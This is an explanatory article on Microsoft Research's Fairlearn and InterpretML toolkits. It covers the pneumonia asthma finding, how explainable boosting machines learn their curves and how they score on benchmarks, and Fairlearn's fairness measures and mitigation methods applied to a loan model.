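# Fairlearn and InterpretML: Microsoft Research's toolkits for fairer and more readable machine learning models

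## Background: two toolkits and the pneumonia study behind one of them (1990s to 2015)

Fairlearn and InterpretML are free, open-source toolkits for people who build machine learning models in the programming language Python. Both began at Microsoft, and both are mainly for tabular data, which is laid out in rows (patients, loan applicants) and columns (age, income, blood pressure). Fairlearn measures how a model's errors and decisions differ between groups of people, and offers algorithms that reduce the differences. Miroslav Dudík of Microsoft Research started it to accompany a research paper, according to Fairlearn's *About Us* page. A 2023 paper, *Fairlearn*, by Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, dates the start to May 2018. InterpretML trains models that people can read, and also explains models that they cannot. Microsoft released it in May 2019 with a blog post, *Creating AI glass boxes*,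 and Nori, Jenkins and colleagues described its design that September in *InterpretML*. One of those colleagues was Rich Caruana, whose work on pneumonia patients, begun in the 1990s, led to the toolkit's main model.

A model here is a formula that turns the columns of one row into a prediction. A training program adjusts the numbers in the formula until its outputs fit a set of past cases, and the builders then score it on cases they held back, called the test set. Logistic regression, a standard method in medical statistics, multiplies each column by a weight and adds up the results, so a doctor can see from the weights how much each column counts. A neural net passes the columns through layers of weighted sums. One of the nets in the pneumonia project had about 600 weights and another had more than 15,000, and a doctor could not interpret any of them individually.

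The neural net is a black-box model because its workings are too complex for a person to follow. A company can also make a simple model a black box by keeping it secret. A glass-box model is designed so that a person can read directly how each input affects the prediction. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model's predictions, produced by running a separate method on the trained model without changing it.

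The usual score for such models is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who lived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the risks, so a model could overstate every patient's risk by half and still have an excellent AUC.

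### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in the Cost-Effective Health-Care project at the University of Pittsburgh set out to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Hospital care cost roughly 20 times as much as home care, and hospital stays can be dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The group wanted a model that would predict each patient's risk before doctors decided whether to admit them.

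The pneumonia research used two sets of patient records. The larger covered 14,199 patients admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used this set to compare eight methods by the share of predicted survivors who died. All eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The smaller set covered 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of whom had stayed at home.

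The project's best-known numbers come from the smaller dataset, on which a neural net reached an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The figures match the 0.863 and 0.774 that Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) reported in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* for predicting a "dire outcome", meaning death, a severe complication or certain admissions to intensive care. That gap probably exaggerates the advantage of neural nets. Logistic regression scored 0.828 with 1,200 training cases but did worse with 1,601, possibly, the researchers thought, because of how they selected its variables. Two much simpler methods, a rule learner and a basic probability model, scored 0.851 and 0.854. On the larger dataset, the neural net's lead over logistic regression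 was only about 0.02.

The neural net was the group's most accurate model, but the group decided against using it on patients because of a rule found by the rule learner, a program that searches the records for if-then statements. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) give a typical rule in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*: if the systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk. One night the program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

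Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the researchers took the rule to the next project meeting. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) reports that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They explained that asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care, and had probably sought help sooner because they watched their breathing. The treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana and colleagues state this explanation as fact in the 2015 paper, but in the 2017 account Caruana presents it as the doctors' informed judgement. Neither text gives the number of asthmatics who went to intensive care.

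The rule correctly described who died in those hospitals, but it was dangerous as a guide to admission. Hospitals relying on a model that scored asthmatics as low risk would send them home, away from the care that had made their risk low. Cooper and colleagues had explained this weakness in their 1997 paper. The larger dataset contained only hospital patients, so anyone using it to choose people for home treatment had to assume that patients who were very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. That assumption fails for asthmatics. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would produce the right data, but the researchers judged it unethical.

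The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the team could correct it by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or a positive number. They had little doubt that the neural net had learned it too, and they could have repaired the net for asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthmatics or dropping the asthma column. They worried more about other patterns the net might have learned. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, a neural net could learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home, without anyone knowing it had learned this. The group had found the asthma problem only because it was visible in a different, readable model. They therefore went forward with logistic regression.

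*A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, presents a scoring rule that sorts patients into five classes. The rule was also based on a logistic regression on the 14,199 patients.

### A model made of curves

Two decades later Caruana, by then at Microsoft Research, returned to the larger dataset with a model that aimed to be as accurate as the neural net and as readable as the logistic regression. It builds on the generalized additive model, or GAM, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed in the 1980s:

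g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the patient's value for feature j (a column in the data, such as age), and fⱼ is that feature's shape function, a curve that gives a score for each value the feature can take. The model adds these scores to a baseline, β₀. On the left, E[y] is the expected outcome, in this case the probability of death p, and the link function g converts it to the scale on which the scores are added. For yes-or-no outcomes, that scale is log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Logistic regression is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line.

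A plain GAM has no way to express an effect of one feature that depends on another. The GA2M adds a limited number of pairs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A person can view each pair as a heat map. For example, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest in the youngest adults, probably because they have had the disease since childhood and treatment has not cured it. The training procedure fits the best GAM first, then ranks all possible pairs by how much they can add to it. With 46 features there are 1,035 pairs, and the pneumonia model uses 10, for 56 terms in all. InterpretML's explainable boosting machine is a fast implementation of the GA2M that learns its curves from small decision trees, one feature at a time.

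A doctor could work out such a model's prediction on paper by adding up scores. If the baseline risk is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9 and the log odds are ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197. If the patient is 86 years old, which adds 0.35, and all the other scores cancel out, the total is −1.847. Converting back with p = 1/(1 + e^(−total)) gives a risk of about 14%. A fever above 41.5 °C adds a full point or more. With exactly one point, the same patient's total becomes −0.847 and the risk about 30%. One point always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the change in risk depends on the starting risk.

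Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 of the pneumonia patients and tested them on the other 4,352, the same split as in the 1990s. They also ran a second study, on hospital readmission. In the AUC results below, LogitBoost is a form of boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and random forests average many larger ones.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
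| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The pneumonia scores differ by less than 0.02, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. They are weak evidence that the GA2M is the best of the five models, but fairly good evidence that making it readable did not reduce its accuracy. The table doesn't include a neural net, but Caruana wrote in 2017 that the new model was as accurate as the best nets from the 1990s, which fits the earlier lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression. Much of the gain seems to come from the curves. The logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had set by hand (ages 40 to 54, 55 to 63 and so on), and when the researchers forced the GA2M to use the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

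### Finding the asthma term again

In the new model's second graph, a history of asthma wrongly lowered the risk score. The error was visible in the graph itself, without the separate rule learner that had been needed before. Caruana and colleagues describe two repairs. An expert can delete the asthma term, which sets its contribution to zero for everyone, or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the score. Deleting a term does not push predictions up or down overall, because the training procedure centres every graph so that its average over the training patients is zero.

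Caruana advises against deleting the asthma column from the data and retraining. In slides for another talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), he insists that potentially offending features must stay in the model. The likely reason is that when a feature is removed before training, the graphs of correlated features shift to take over part of its effect, so the pattern remains in the model but is harder to see.

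In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death, and Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended investigating before removing or editing the terms. The 1990s project had missed these patterns because its rule learner produced no rules about them. This omission is the best support for the decision to shelve the neural net, though it is indirect. Caruana believes the old net had also learned the chest pain pattern, but reports no test of it.

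The heart rate curve had a gap in the middle because the dataset contained no patients with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The records coded normal or unmeasured values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero. The age curve dropped slightly after 100, which the researchers attributed to mild overfitting (fitting chance features of a few cases), since very few patients were that old.

Whether a pattern needs repair depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want the asthma term left alone, because asthmatics who get the usual treatment die less often. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs it changed. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so a model with the asthma term repaired may well have a slightly lower AUC on them while being safer to use. Someone with medical knowledge therefore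 has to decide whether to repair it. The 2015 paper does not report a trial of a repaired model on patients.

### Readmission, and a warning about causes

The second study in the paper used the method at a much larger scale to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The researchers trained on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested on 100,823 from 2013, with 3,956 features for each patient, including laboratory results and summaries of doctors' notes. The GA2M scored 0.7833 and LogitBoost 0.7835, practically a tie, and both were well ahead of logistic regression at 0.7523.

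This model was harder to read because it had 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues accept that experts cannot carefully examine thousands of graphs. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, or reading the model one patient at a time, starting with the terms that raise that patient's risk most. One patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year. For another, also at 93%, the top six terms were all drugs, mostly for cancer or for suppressing the immune system. Together they added about 1.5 points, enough to multiply the odds by more than four. A doctor can make sense of such a list, but in a model this large, a dangerous term that matters for few patients could go unnoticed. This is a milder form of the worry that kept the neural net from being used.

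The researchers also warn against reading the graphs as causal. The second patient's drugs did not necessarily cause the high risk; the model shows only that large doses of them are associated with readmission, and a doctor has to infer that the cancer is probably not responding to treatment. The pneumonia model's age curve is harder to explain. Risk jumps at about 67 and again at about 86. Retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity or health insurance, and doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. Either jump could also come from overfitting, or from a correlation with something the hospitals never recorded. Caruana and colleagues could see the jumps because the model was readable, but they could not tell from the graph which explanation was right.

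## InterpretML and the explainable boosting machine (2012 to 2026)

The model that Caruana's group used on the pneumonia records came from two earlier papers. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), by Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and Johannes Gehrke, used small decision trees to learn a GAM's shape functions. Statisticians had usually used splines, which are smooth curves joined from polynomial pieces. Trees can reproduce a sudden jump in risk that a spline tends to smooth over. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013), by the same three researchers and the statistician Giles Hooker, added terms for pairs of features, which turned the GAM into a GA2M. Nori and colleagues credit both papers for the training procedure of the explainable boosting machine (EBM), InterpretML's version of the GA2M.

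### How an EBM learns its curves

Training begins by sorting each feature's values into bins, usually at most 255 or 511 per feature according to Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*. The program first predicts the average outcome for everyone. It then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the error for each case, meaning the actual outcome minus the current prediction.
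2. Fit a very small decision tree to the errors using one feature only. The tree divides the feature's bins into a few groups and gives each group its average error.
3. Multiply the tree's values by the learning rate, a small number such as 0.01, and add the result to that feature's shape function.
4. Move to the next feature. One pass through all the features is a round.

Suppose a model predicts how many days each of four patients will spend in hospital, based on their age group and whether they have a fever. The average stay is 6 days, so the model starts by predicting 6 for each patient. The table shows the errors over two rounds, with a learning rate of 0.1 to make the changes visible.

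| Patient | Actual days | Error at start | Round 1, age | Round 1, fever | Round 2, age | Round 2, fever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger, no fever | 2 | −4 | −3.7 | −3.5 | −3.23 | −3.05 |
| Younger, fever | 4 | −2 | −1.7 | −1.9 | −1.63 | −1.81 |
| Older, no fever | 6 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.37 | −0.19 |
| Older, fever | 12 | +6 | +5.7 | +5.5 | +5.23 | +5.05 |

The younger patients start with errors of −4 and −2, so the age tree predicts their average, −3, and predicts +3 for the older patients. A tenth of each prediction is added to the age curve, which becomes −0.3 for younger patients and +0.3 for older ones. The fever tree is then fitted to the new errors, which average −2 without fever and +2 with it, so the fever curve becomes −0.2 and +0.2. After the second round, the age curve is at ±0.57 and the fever curve at ±0.38. Each round moves the curves a tenth of the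 remaining distance to their final values, ±3 for age and ±2 for fever, and after 50 rounds both are within 1% of them.

The model now predicts 1, 5, 7 and 11 days. The remaining errors are +1, −1, −1 and +1, which average zero in each age group and both with and without fever, so no tree that uses a single feature can reduce them. The program now looks for useful pairs of features with FAST, a method from the 2013 paper. FAST cuts each of two features once, which sorts the cases into four blocks, and ranks the pair by how much adding each block's average error to the predictions would reduce the total error. Here the four blocks are the four patients, and a pair term of +1, −1, −1 and +1 removes the error completely. Fitting one patient per block would be overfitting, so real training needs many cases in each block.

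For yes-or-no outcomes, the procedure is the same, except that the scores add up on the log-odds scale. The program also trains several models on different random samples of the data and averages their curves, because a single model's curves can be jagged.

Since each tree uses one feature, the program can add up the outputs of all of a feature's trees and store the result as a table with one score per bin. It can then discard the trees. To make a prediction, the program looks up one score per feature and per pair and adds them to the baseline. For the older patient with a fever, the total is 6 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 12.

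### Why the steps are small and the features take turns

A low learning rate splits an effect almost evenly between two columns that carry the same information, such as a patient's age and year of birth. With a rate of 1, whichever column went first would get the whole effect on its first turn. With a rate of 0.1, if age goes first, it gets 10% of the effect, year of birth gets 10% of the remaining 90%, and so on, until age has 52.6% and year of birth has 47.4%. In general, the column that goes first ends with a share of 1/(2 − λ), where λ is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, that share is 50.3%, so the order hardly matters.

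Fixed turns also help when two columns are nearly identical. Many boosting programs instead pick whichever feature reduces the error most at each step, so the column with a tiny advantage can take most of the effect. InterpretML no longer relies on strict turns alone. Its *Releases* page lists a March 2024 update to a "greedy" option of this kind. The same version raised the default maximum from 5,000 rounds to 25,000 to improve accuracy.

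### The package and its first accuracy test

The 2019 package gave glass-box models, including linear models, rule lists and the EBM, the same interface as several post-hoc methods. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features, LIME fits a simple model around one prediction, and a partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. The package's commands follow the style of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, and a dashboard displays the explanations together. Nori and colleagues wanted to make the methods easy to compare because they thought the field was at an early stage and no method was best for every use.

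They compared the EBM with four other models on five datasets. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular programs for building boosted trees, where a single tree can combine many features. The scores are AUCs.

| Dataset (rows) | EBM | XGBoost | LightGBM | Random forest | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease (303) | 0.916 | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| Breast cancer (569) | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
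| Telecom churn (7,043) | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| Adult income (32,561) | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Credit fraud (284,807) | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.685 | 0.950 | 0.979 |

The EBM was first or tied for first on four of the five datasets. But five is a small sample, and the EBM's clearest lead was on the smallest dataset, heart disease. Later results cast doubt on that lead. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reprints later figures from InterpretML's documentation that put the EBM at 0.898 on heart disease and logistic regression at 0.895 ± 0.030. Liyanage and Thayasivam's own run of the EBM scored 0.887.

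Every model also ran with its default settings. LightGBM scored 0.685 on credit fraud, far below the other scores, probably because the defaults suited the data badly. The EBM seems to lose little from its defaults. When Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned it on three of these datasets, the AUC changed by less than 0.002 each time, although training time on the income data fell from 240 seconds to 26. Larger tests have since shown that boosted trees gain much more from tuning, so a comparison at default settings favors the EBM.

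### Larger tests in 2025 and 2026

The best independent evidence comes from *TabArena*, a benchmark with a public leaderboard by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025). They examined 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks, each with 500 to 250,000 training rows. Several of the researchers had developed competing models, but the EBM's own developers supplied the range of settings tried for it. The researchers also let some EBM runs exceed the one-hour limit, which slightly helped the EBM's results.

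TabArena rates models with Elo scores, as in chess. The model with the lower error on a dataset wins, and a 400-point lead means expected odds of 10 to 1. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points. The table compares the 2025 ratings with those Cheng, Gao and colleagues published in *TabAbax* on 31 October 2026. "Combined" means a weighted average of models with different settings.

| Model | 2025 | October 2026 |
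| --- | --- | --- |
| EBM, default | 1,202 | 1,192 |
| EBM, tuned | 1,236 | 1,220 |
| EBM, tuned and combined | 1,292 | 1,254 |
| XGBoost, default | 1,229 | 1,209 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,409 | 1,336 |
| XGBoost, tuned and combined | 1,446 | 1,359 |
| Highest-rated model | 1,569 | 1,957 |

A model's rating depends on which other models it is compared with, so the small fall in the EBM's rating does not mean that it got worse. In 2025, tuning raised XGBoost's rating by 180 points and the EBM's by only 34. The two are close at default settings, as in the 2019 comparison, but far apart after tuning. The combined EBM's rating also overstates the performance available to someone who wants readable charts, because an average of several EBMs is harder to read than one.

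The newest competitors are much further ahead. A tabular foundation model is a large neural net already trained on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the rest without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), which describes one such model, reports that TabArena's top ten consisted entirely of foundation models and heavily optimised systems that automate model building. The October leader, a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular, was 703 Elo points above the best EBM entry, which means it should have the lower error on about 98% of datasets.

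Elo ratings, however, count wins without measuring their margins, which can be small. On a dataset of credit card defaults, Erickson and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.784 for the combined EBM, 0.788 for TabM, a strong neural net, and 0.745 for logistic regression. On customer churn, the EBM scored 0.924, compared with 0.931 for the best model and 0.816 for logistic regression. In cases like these, the EBM achieves most of the stronger model's improvement over logistic regression.

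The EBM does much worse at regression, which means predicting a quantity instead of a category. In predicting the noise of an aircraft wing section, the combined EBM's typical error was 1.94, compared with 1.44 for XGBoost and 1.07 for an early version of TabPFN. Even a default random forest did slightly better, at 1.90. The pattern was similar for diamond prices. Wing noise was probably hard to predict because it depends on several features jointly, which an EBM limited to single features and pairs cannot express. In Cheng and colleagues' ratings, the default EBM is 20 points above default XGBoost on the 38 classification datasets and 169 below it on the 13 regression datasets, though the regression ratings have wide margins of error because there are so few datasets.

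Credit scoring is one of the fields where readable models are most needed. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, trained models on Lending Club loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans issued from then until 2018. This is a realistic test, because lenders have to use past loans to predict how new ones will perform. The EBM scored 0.674, XGBoost 0.669 and logistic regression 0.665. The differences are small, and the researchers did little tuning and used only one dataset, so the result is better evidence that the EBM matches XGBoost than that it beats it. Matching XGBoost is also less impressive than it was, because *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that the foundation model TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost, the strongest conventional boosted-tree model in its tests, on 13 of 14 loan-default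 datasets.

The EBM predicts quickly because it only looks up scores and adds them. In the 2025 tests, a tuned EBM took 0.02 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, against 0.31 for tuned XGBoost, but training at default settings took more than twice as long.

### Correlated features and models with too many terms

The small learning rate makes the sharing of credit between correlated features stable, but it does not show which feature matters. Age and year of birth would each get a curve about half as steep as the true effect, and a reader could conclude that neither is very important. Sharing credit also makes the model harder to repair. If the pneumonia data had contained a column for inhaler prescriptions, asthma's misleading effect could have been spread over both columns, and deleting the asthma term would have left part of that effect in the model.

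Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned an EBM on the income data with a penalty for predicting high incomes at different rates for men and women. The importance score of the sex column fell from 0.437 to 0.140, and the AUC stayed at about 0.93. They took the lower score as evidence that the model relied less on sex. But the dataset also has a column with values such as "husband" and "wife", which also indicate sex, so the lower score is weak evidence by itself.

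One remedy is to remove redundant features before training. Schwartz and colleagues dropped lower-ranked features that were highly correlated with others, and the EBM's AUC rose slightly, from 0.6720 to 0.6725. This leaves fewer curves that share an effect, although someone still has to choose which feature to keep.

Removing columns also shortens a model, which matters when it has thousands of terms, as the hospital readmission model does. On the Lending Club data, which has more than 80 features, Schwartz and colleagues found that adding features beyond the top ten brought no substantial improvement. Nine pair terms improved their accuracy measures by at most 0.4%, so they suggest that lenders can sometimes leave pairs out. Ten features may not be enough for hospital records, because a rare condition can be decisive for a few patients but contribute almost nothing on average.

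Pair terms are also easy to misread. In the Lending Club model, the heat map for income and loan size seemed to show that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. Schwartz and colleagues thought this went against financial sense. But the heat map is only an adjustment to the separate curves for income and loan size, both of which pointed in the expected direction. A reader has to add all three scores to know what the model predicts for such a borrower.

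### Error bars

A bump in a curve at age 86 is more convincing if it would reappear in a new sample of patients. EBMs estimate this by training repeatedly on resampled data and measuring how much the curves vary. The method is slow, because Nori and colleagues recommended training 100 models for the best results. Fang and colleagues also point out that it has no firm theoretical justification.

Their alternative changes how the trees combine. An ordinary EBM adds each new tree t to a curve f, so that after round b

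f_b = f_(b−1) + λt_b

Fang and colleagues use a moving average instead:

f_b = ((b − 1)/b) f_(b−1) + (λ/b) t_b

As the rounds continue, the averaged curves converge to the solution of kernel ridge regression, a well-understood statistical method in which every point on a curve is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. The researchers can therefore calculate confidence intervals from the weights without retraining. The calculation works on bins, so the time for each interval does not grow with the number of rows. Averaging also shrinks the curves, so the researchers multiply them by (1 + λ)/λ to correct the shrinkage.

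The guarantees are for large samples and assume that the true relationship is a sum of single-feature curves without sudden jumps, and that the way the trees divide the data does not depend on the outcomes they average. Fang and colleagues report that the method tends to work well even when the conditions on the trees fail. The assumption about jumps is more of a problem in medicine, where a rule that starts treatment at a certain age can produce a jump. The theory also implies that a curve's typical error shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes eight times as many cases. Even the misleading asthma effect would probably have had a narrow interval, because a narrow interval shows only that a pattern is stable.

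### Editing a model by hand

Experts can edit an EBM's curves directly with GAM Changer, a browser tool that Zijie Wang, Alex Kale and colleagues presented in 2021. A user can select part of a curve, move it, smooth it or force it to rise steadily, and see how the edit affects accuracy. The tool makes the pneumonia repairs practical for people who do not program, but it also makes it easy to build a mistaken belief into a model. Testing on past data cannot always reveal the mistake, because a good repair may also lower the measured accuracy.

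Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, measured the effect of expert changes in one case. They trained an EBM to imitate a black-box controller that decides when an offshore wind farm in Belgium should reduce its output to help balance the grid. In the EBM, a surplus built up earlier in a 15-minute period changed the farm's target output even when a forecasting error had caused the surplus. Experts could not justify this to the grid operator, so the researchers replaced the term for the surplus with a pair term and retrained the model on the effects that experts accepted.

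Without any control, the farm's average cost for deviating from its schedule was €3.22 per megawatt per period in simulations with real data. The black-box controller reduced it to €0.21, the full EBM to €0.36 and the experts' version to €0.63. Giving more weight to financially important decisions during training lowered the cost of the experts' version to €0.58. Making the model justifiable therefore sacrificed some of the savings, but the cost was still far below the €1.47 under the simple price rule common in the industry.

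### The package in 2026

InterpretML remains in active development. In July 2026, the newest version of *interpret-core* listed on piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages, was 0.7.8, released on 17 March 2026 after 14 other releases since the start of June 2025. InterpretML (2026) had released version 0.7.7 on 14 March, with support for Python 3.14 and faster EBM predictions, especially for single cases. A version for R, a programming language popular with statisticians, reached 0.1.35 on 3 March. Jenkins, Nori and colleagues (2026), in *interpret*, name Rich Caruana as the R package's maintainer. Its four listed authors, Samuel Jenkins, Harsha Nori, Paul Koch and Caruana, are the same four who wrote the 2019 paper.

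## Fairlearn: from a research algorithm to an independent project (2018 to 2026)

Fairlearn started with a single algorithm. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) showed how to train a yes-or-no model under a fairness rule, such as approving men and women for loans at the same rate. The Fairlearn package accompanied the paper. piwheels dates the package's first version to 21 June 2018 and the next to November 2019.

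Meanwhile, Miroslav Dudík, Hanna Wallach and their collaborators tried to bring the method to companies, but found that the need for it was fairly rare. According to Fairlearn's *About Us* page, practitioners usually had more basic problems to solve first. Many needed to find out whether their model treated groups differently, and many of their models predicted quantities or ranked items instead of answering yes or no. Contributors from Microsoft Research and the Azure machine learning team expanded the package in late 2019 and made measuring differences between groups a key part of it.

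### Two harms and two definitions

Fairlearn's developers define unfairness by its effects on people, because the causes are hard to separate. The toolkit covers two kinds of harm. An allocation harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities, resources or information from a group. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a system that was less likely to recommend Black patients for extra care than white patients of similar health. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one group, such as when image software makes more errors on women with darker skin.

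Fairlearn cannot directly reduce other harms, such as stereotyping, according to a white paper also called *Fairlearn* (Bird, Dudík and colleagues, 2020). For example, the Turkish sentence "O bir hemşire" does not give the nurse's sex, so a program that translates it as "She is a nurse" reinforces a stereotype.

To look for either of the harms it covers, a user runs a disaggregated evaluation, which means computing a performance measure separately for each group. The column that defines the groups, such as sex or age, is the sensitive feature. Which measure to compare depends on the definition of fairness. Demographic parity requires that every group a has the same selection rate:

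E[h(X) | A = a] = E[h(X)]

Here h(X) is the model's decision, 1 for selected and 0 for not selected, and A is the sensitive feature. Equalized odds also takes the actual outcome Y into account:

E[h(X) | A = a, Y = y] = E[h(X) | Y = y]

This has to hold for both outcomes, so every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A perfect model selects exactly those 80 people. It satisfies equalized odds, since it makes no errors, but it violates demographic parity by selecting 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Demographic parity also allows a model to choose carefully among the men and pick women at random, as long as it selects both groups at the same rate. Agarwal and colleagues present equalized odds as a remedy for both flaws.

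Equalized odds has its own weakness, because it treats the recorded outcomes as correct. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* describe a company that trains a hiring model on past job evaluations. If biased managers gave women worse reviews, the model can look accurate while repeating the managers' bias, and equal error rates would not reveal the problem.

### Measuring a loan model

Fairlearn's main measuring tool is MetricFrame. A user gives it the actual outcomes, the model's predictions, the sensitive feature and one or more measures, such as the false positive rate. It computes each measure for each group and can report the differences or ratios between groups.

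Dudík, Chen and colleagues (2020), from Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, made such a comparison for a loan model in *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit*. Their data covered more than 300,000 loan applications with 121 features each, and about 8% of the applicants had defaulted. They trained a LightGBM model on 70% of the applications and tested it on the rest. The model estimated each applicant's probability of default without using sex as an input, and a cut-off turned the estimate into a decision to approve or reject.

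A "positive" here is a predicted default, so a false positive means rejecting someone who would have repaid, and a false negative means approving someone who later defaults.

| Group | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Men | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Overall | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The model rejected 35 of every 100 men who would have repaid and 27 of every 100 such women. The equalized odds difference is 0.08, the larger of the two gaps.

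The table shows that women who default are more likely than men who default to have been approved. Dudík and colleagues instead write that women are more likely to default when given a loan. The overall rates imply that women made up about half of the defaulters and about five-eighths of everyone else. Those figures suggest that approved women would default less often than approved men, at roughly 3% compared with 5%, though this is only an estimate because the published rates are rounded.

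Dudík and colleagues assumed that a default costs the lender 11.5 times as much as turning away a good customer. They consider this ratio realistic and also chose it because it keeps the measure simple. Good customers outnumber defaulters by the same ratio, 92 to 8, so the two error rates count equally, and the weighted error is their average, 0.32. At the cut-off that minimizes this error, the model rejects about a third of all applicants, and more than four-fifths of those rejected would have repaid. A lender with a different cost ratio would choose a different cut-off and might find different gaps.

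### A separate cut-off for each group

Raising the single cut-off lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate for both sexes, so the gap between men and women shrinks only when the model becomes much worse. Reducing the gap to 0.04 this way raised the weighted error to 0.40.

ThresholdOptimizer leaves the trained model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off, using a method that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro published in 2016. It calculates each group's error rates at every possible cut-off. Among the pairs of error rates that all groups can reach, it picks the one with the lowest overall error. Equalized odds may need more than one cut-off per group, because each cut-off sets both error rates and matching one across groups can leave the other unequal. In that case the program chooses at random between cut-offs for some members of a group. Demographic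 parity is simpler because it has only one rate to match.

On the loan model, the cut-off effectively rose for men and fell for women. The false positive rate became 0.31 for both. The false negative rates became 0.34 for women and 0.35 for men, and the weighted error stayed at 0.32.

However, the lender has to know each applicant's sex when it decides, and apply a different standard to each sex. Dudík and colleagues state that this is illegal under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rules have a narrow exception for age-specific cut-offs but none for sex. An American lender therefore could not use this method, even though it performed so well on this example.

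### Reweighting and retraining

The 2018 method needs the sensitive feature only during training. Agarwal and colleagues look for the most accurate model that keeps the gaps between groups within set limits:

minimize err(Q) subject to Mμ(Q) ≤ c

Q is the model, or a mix of several models. The list μ(Q) contains the rates that the fairness definition compares, M subtracts them from each other to give the gaps, and c holds the permitted gaps. The researchers combine the error and the gaps into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

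L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + λᵀ(Mμ(Q) − c)

Each number in λ is a price on exceeding one of the limits. The solution is the balance point of a game in which one player chooses the model to make L as small as possible and the other chooses the prices to make L as large as possible. The program finds it by repeating these steps:

1. Use the current prices to work out what each possible decision would cost for each training case.
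2. Turn the costs into labels and weights, and train an ordinary model on the reweighted data.
3. Measure the new model's gaps. Raise the price of each limit it exceeds and lower the others.
4. Average all the models so far. Stop when neither player could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing its choice.

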